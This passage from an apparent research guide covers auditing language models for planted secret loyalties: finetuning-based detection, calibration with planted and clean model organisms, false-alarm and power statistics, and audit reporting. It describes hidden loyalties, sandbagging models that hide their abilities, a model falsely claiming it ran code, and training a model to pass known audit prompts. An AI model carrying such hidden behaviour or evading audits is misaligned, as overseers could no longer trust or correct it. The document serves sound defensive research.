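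An effect missing from the reference model suggests that later training introduced it, but this may have been accidental. A loyalty that appears only under peculiar conditions, or that the model hides when asked, is harder to explain innocently. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which summarizes Kwon and colleagues' paper, suggests looking inside the model for signs that one entity has a special influence on its actions, but warns that ordinary knowledge about a person may be hard to distinguish from loyalty to them.

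*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different check, which gives a model a small amount of extra training toward a suspected behavior and measures how readily the model adopts it. One Qwen model is known to claim falsely that it ran code. Training only 5% of the trainable parameters brought this behavior to 64% of the level it reached with full training. The level stayed at zero for two behaviors the model was not known to have.

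An auditor could compare a flagged name with its peers in this way, but only with permission to train a copy of the model. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. A model might also learn to favor a name faster because it already has ordinary positive associations with that name.

Proof of intent has to come from other evidence, such as training data, access logs and witnesses. Someone might even plant favoritism toward a rival to discredit him. Until investigators have that evidence, the auditor should report that the model favors a name, not that the person behind the name corrupted it.

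### Calibration with planted cases

The error rates calculated so far depend on assumptions about prompts, graders and ordinary names. To check the whole procedure, one team can prepare some models with a known favoritism and some without, and a second team can audit them all without knowing which are which. The share of models with planted favoritism in which the second team flags the right name estimates the power, and the share of clean models in which it flags any name estimates the false alarm rate.

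*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 models, each planted with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An automated investigator examined each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Averaged over the investigator's tools, at least one guess was correct in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. The groups differed only in how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviors, so an auditor who calibrates on one kind of planted model can badly misjudge the audit's power on another kind.

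All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted behavior, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that did include clean models. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their true abilities in tests. The other three were honest but had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. After up to 160 hours of work, the auditing team had classified only one of the five correctly and had flagged all three honest models. When the rules allowed the team to train the models, it classified two correctly.

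Clean models in a loyalty audit should be similarly difficult, and some should have strong but ordinary biases toward certain names, since any procedure would look good on a model that treats everybody alike. Lamerton and Roger's untrained models, some of which gave loyal-looking answers, are an example of what an auditor has to rule out.

Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. If an audit flags nobody in 20 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean models without a false alarm. If the audit finds the principal in 16 of 20 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for its power is 58% to 92%.

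Auditing that many models would take a great many queries, but the auditor can check the statistical part of the procedure with far fewer, using the recorded answers from one clean model. He picks a name at random and changes a fifth of that name's unfavorable answers to favorable ones, which would raise a 50% favorable rate to 60%. He can repeat this thousands of times and count how often the analysis flags the altered name. However, this check doesn't test whether the prompts would bring out a real loyalty or whether the grader would recognize it.

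Models with planted behaviors need checking too. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that many published ones had become worse at ordinary conversation or reasoned in noticeably different ways. In some tests, this damage was related to how well investigators could recover the planted behavior. The paper recommends checking that a model shows the behavior when it should, remains as capable as before and otherwise produces natural output. Kane and colleagues screened the *AuditBench* models against criteria fixed in advance and kept seven that clearly differed from an ordinary model.

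To check the medical biases they had planted, Wang and colleagues used pairs of case descriptions that differ only in the patient's gender, age or race. A planted loyalty would need a similar check with matched names, to confirm that the model has learned to favor the principal and not politicians in general.

Different people should plant the loyalties and write the audit's prompts, because anyone doing both would probably think of the same situations each time. The people planting the loyalties should also occasionally choose a principal who isn't on the auditor's list. Even then, the measured power may be too high for some real cases because, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn, deliberately planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

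### What a clean result supports

For an audit to catch a principal, the name has to be on the list, the prompts have to trigger the loyalty, and the test has to detect the effect. Suppose the list has a 90% chance of including the principal, the prompts have a 50% chance of triggering the loyalty, and the power is 80% if both conditions hold. Then

chance of catching the principal = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

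The audit therefore misses 64% of loyalties. If the auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had one, the probability after a clean result is

0.1 × 0.64 / (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9) = 6.6%

So 1.2 million queries have lowered the auditor's suspicion from 10% to about 7%. An auditor who started at 50% would still be at 39%. The table shows what would help most, starting from the 10% prior.

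| Audit | Chance of catching the principal | Probability of a loyalty after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 36% | 6.6% |
| List certain to include the principal | 40% | 6.3% |
| Power of 99% | 45% | 5.8% |
| Prompts with a 90% chance of triggering the loyalty | 65% | 3.8% |
| All three factors at 95% | 86% | 1.6% |

Better prompts help far more than a longer list or more queries, because they improve the weakest of the three factors. Repeating the audit with the same list and prompts lowers the probability only to 5.9%, and further repeats could not bring it below 5.8%. A second audit with independently written prompts lowers it to about 4.5%.

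The 50% figure is the hardest to justify because the audit doesn't estimate it. Planted cases from an independent team can help, but they can't cover a condition that nobody has imagined. The auditor should therefore give the result for several values.

A 36% chance of detection may still deter an attacker. Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders can deter a rational attacker without making secret loyalties impossible, by making success difficult and the consequences of exposure severe. This takes both credible detection and a credible response.

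A clean result does support the narrower claim, with 95% confidence, that the model doesn't favor any listed name by more than about 15 points on average over prompts like those tested. With 600 queries per name, the highest-scoring innocent name will typically be about 7 points above average. Adding a margin of 8.3 points, which allows for all 2,000 names at once, gives the limit of about 15. This limit is higher than the 10-point effect that the audit had 80% power to detect, because a test with that power still misses a 10-point effect one time in five.

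### What an audit report should state

Readers can judge a flag or a clean result only if they know how the auditor searched. The table lists what a report should include, filled in for the single-stage audit in the running example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,000 names, the rules for choosing them, the forms of each name, and any names added later |
| Model | Exact version, instructions, temperature and dates of testing |
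| Prompts | 600 prompts, each sent once per name, with their topics and who wrote them |
| Queries | 600 per name and 1.2 million in all, plus any pilot rounds |
| Stopping rule | Fixed at 600 queries per name, with no earlier test |
| Correction | Holm's method, with a 5% family-wise error rate over 2,000 names |
| Smallest detectable effect | 10 points on average over all prompts, with 80% power |
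| Ordinary differences | The matched controls or reference model, and any minimum effect |
| Confirmation | About 560 fresh queries for each flagged name, with the new estimate reported separately |
| Calibration | Number of planted models detected and clean models flagged |

The auditor should write down most of these items before the first query and deposit the plan with a third party, who can later check that the list, the threshold and the stopping rule didn't change. It is better to keep the prompts confidential, because a developer or attacker with access to them could train a model to behave well on exactly those prompts. The report can describe their topics and include a few examples, while the third party holds the full set.

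The report should also say how many names the auditor flagged in the first round and how many of those failed confirmation. Readers need these counts to judge how many false flags the procedure produces, but publishing the failed names would needlessly harm innocent people.
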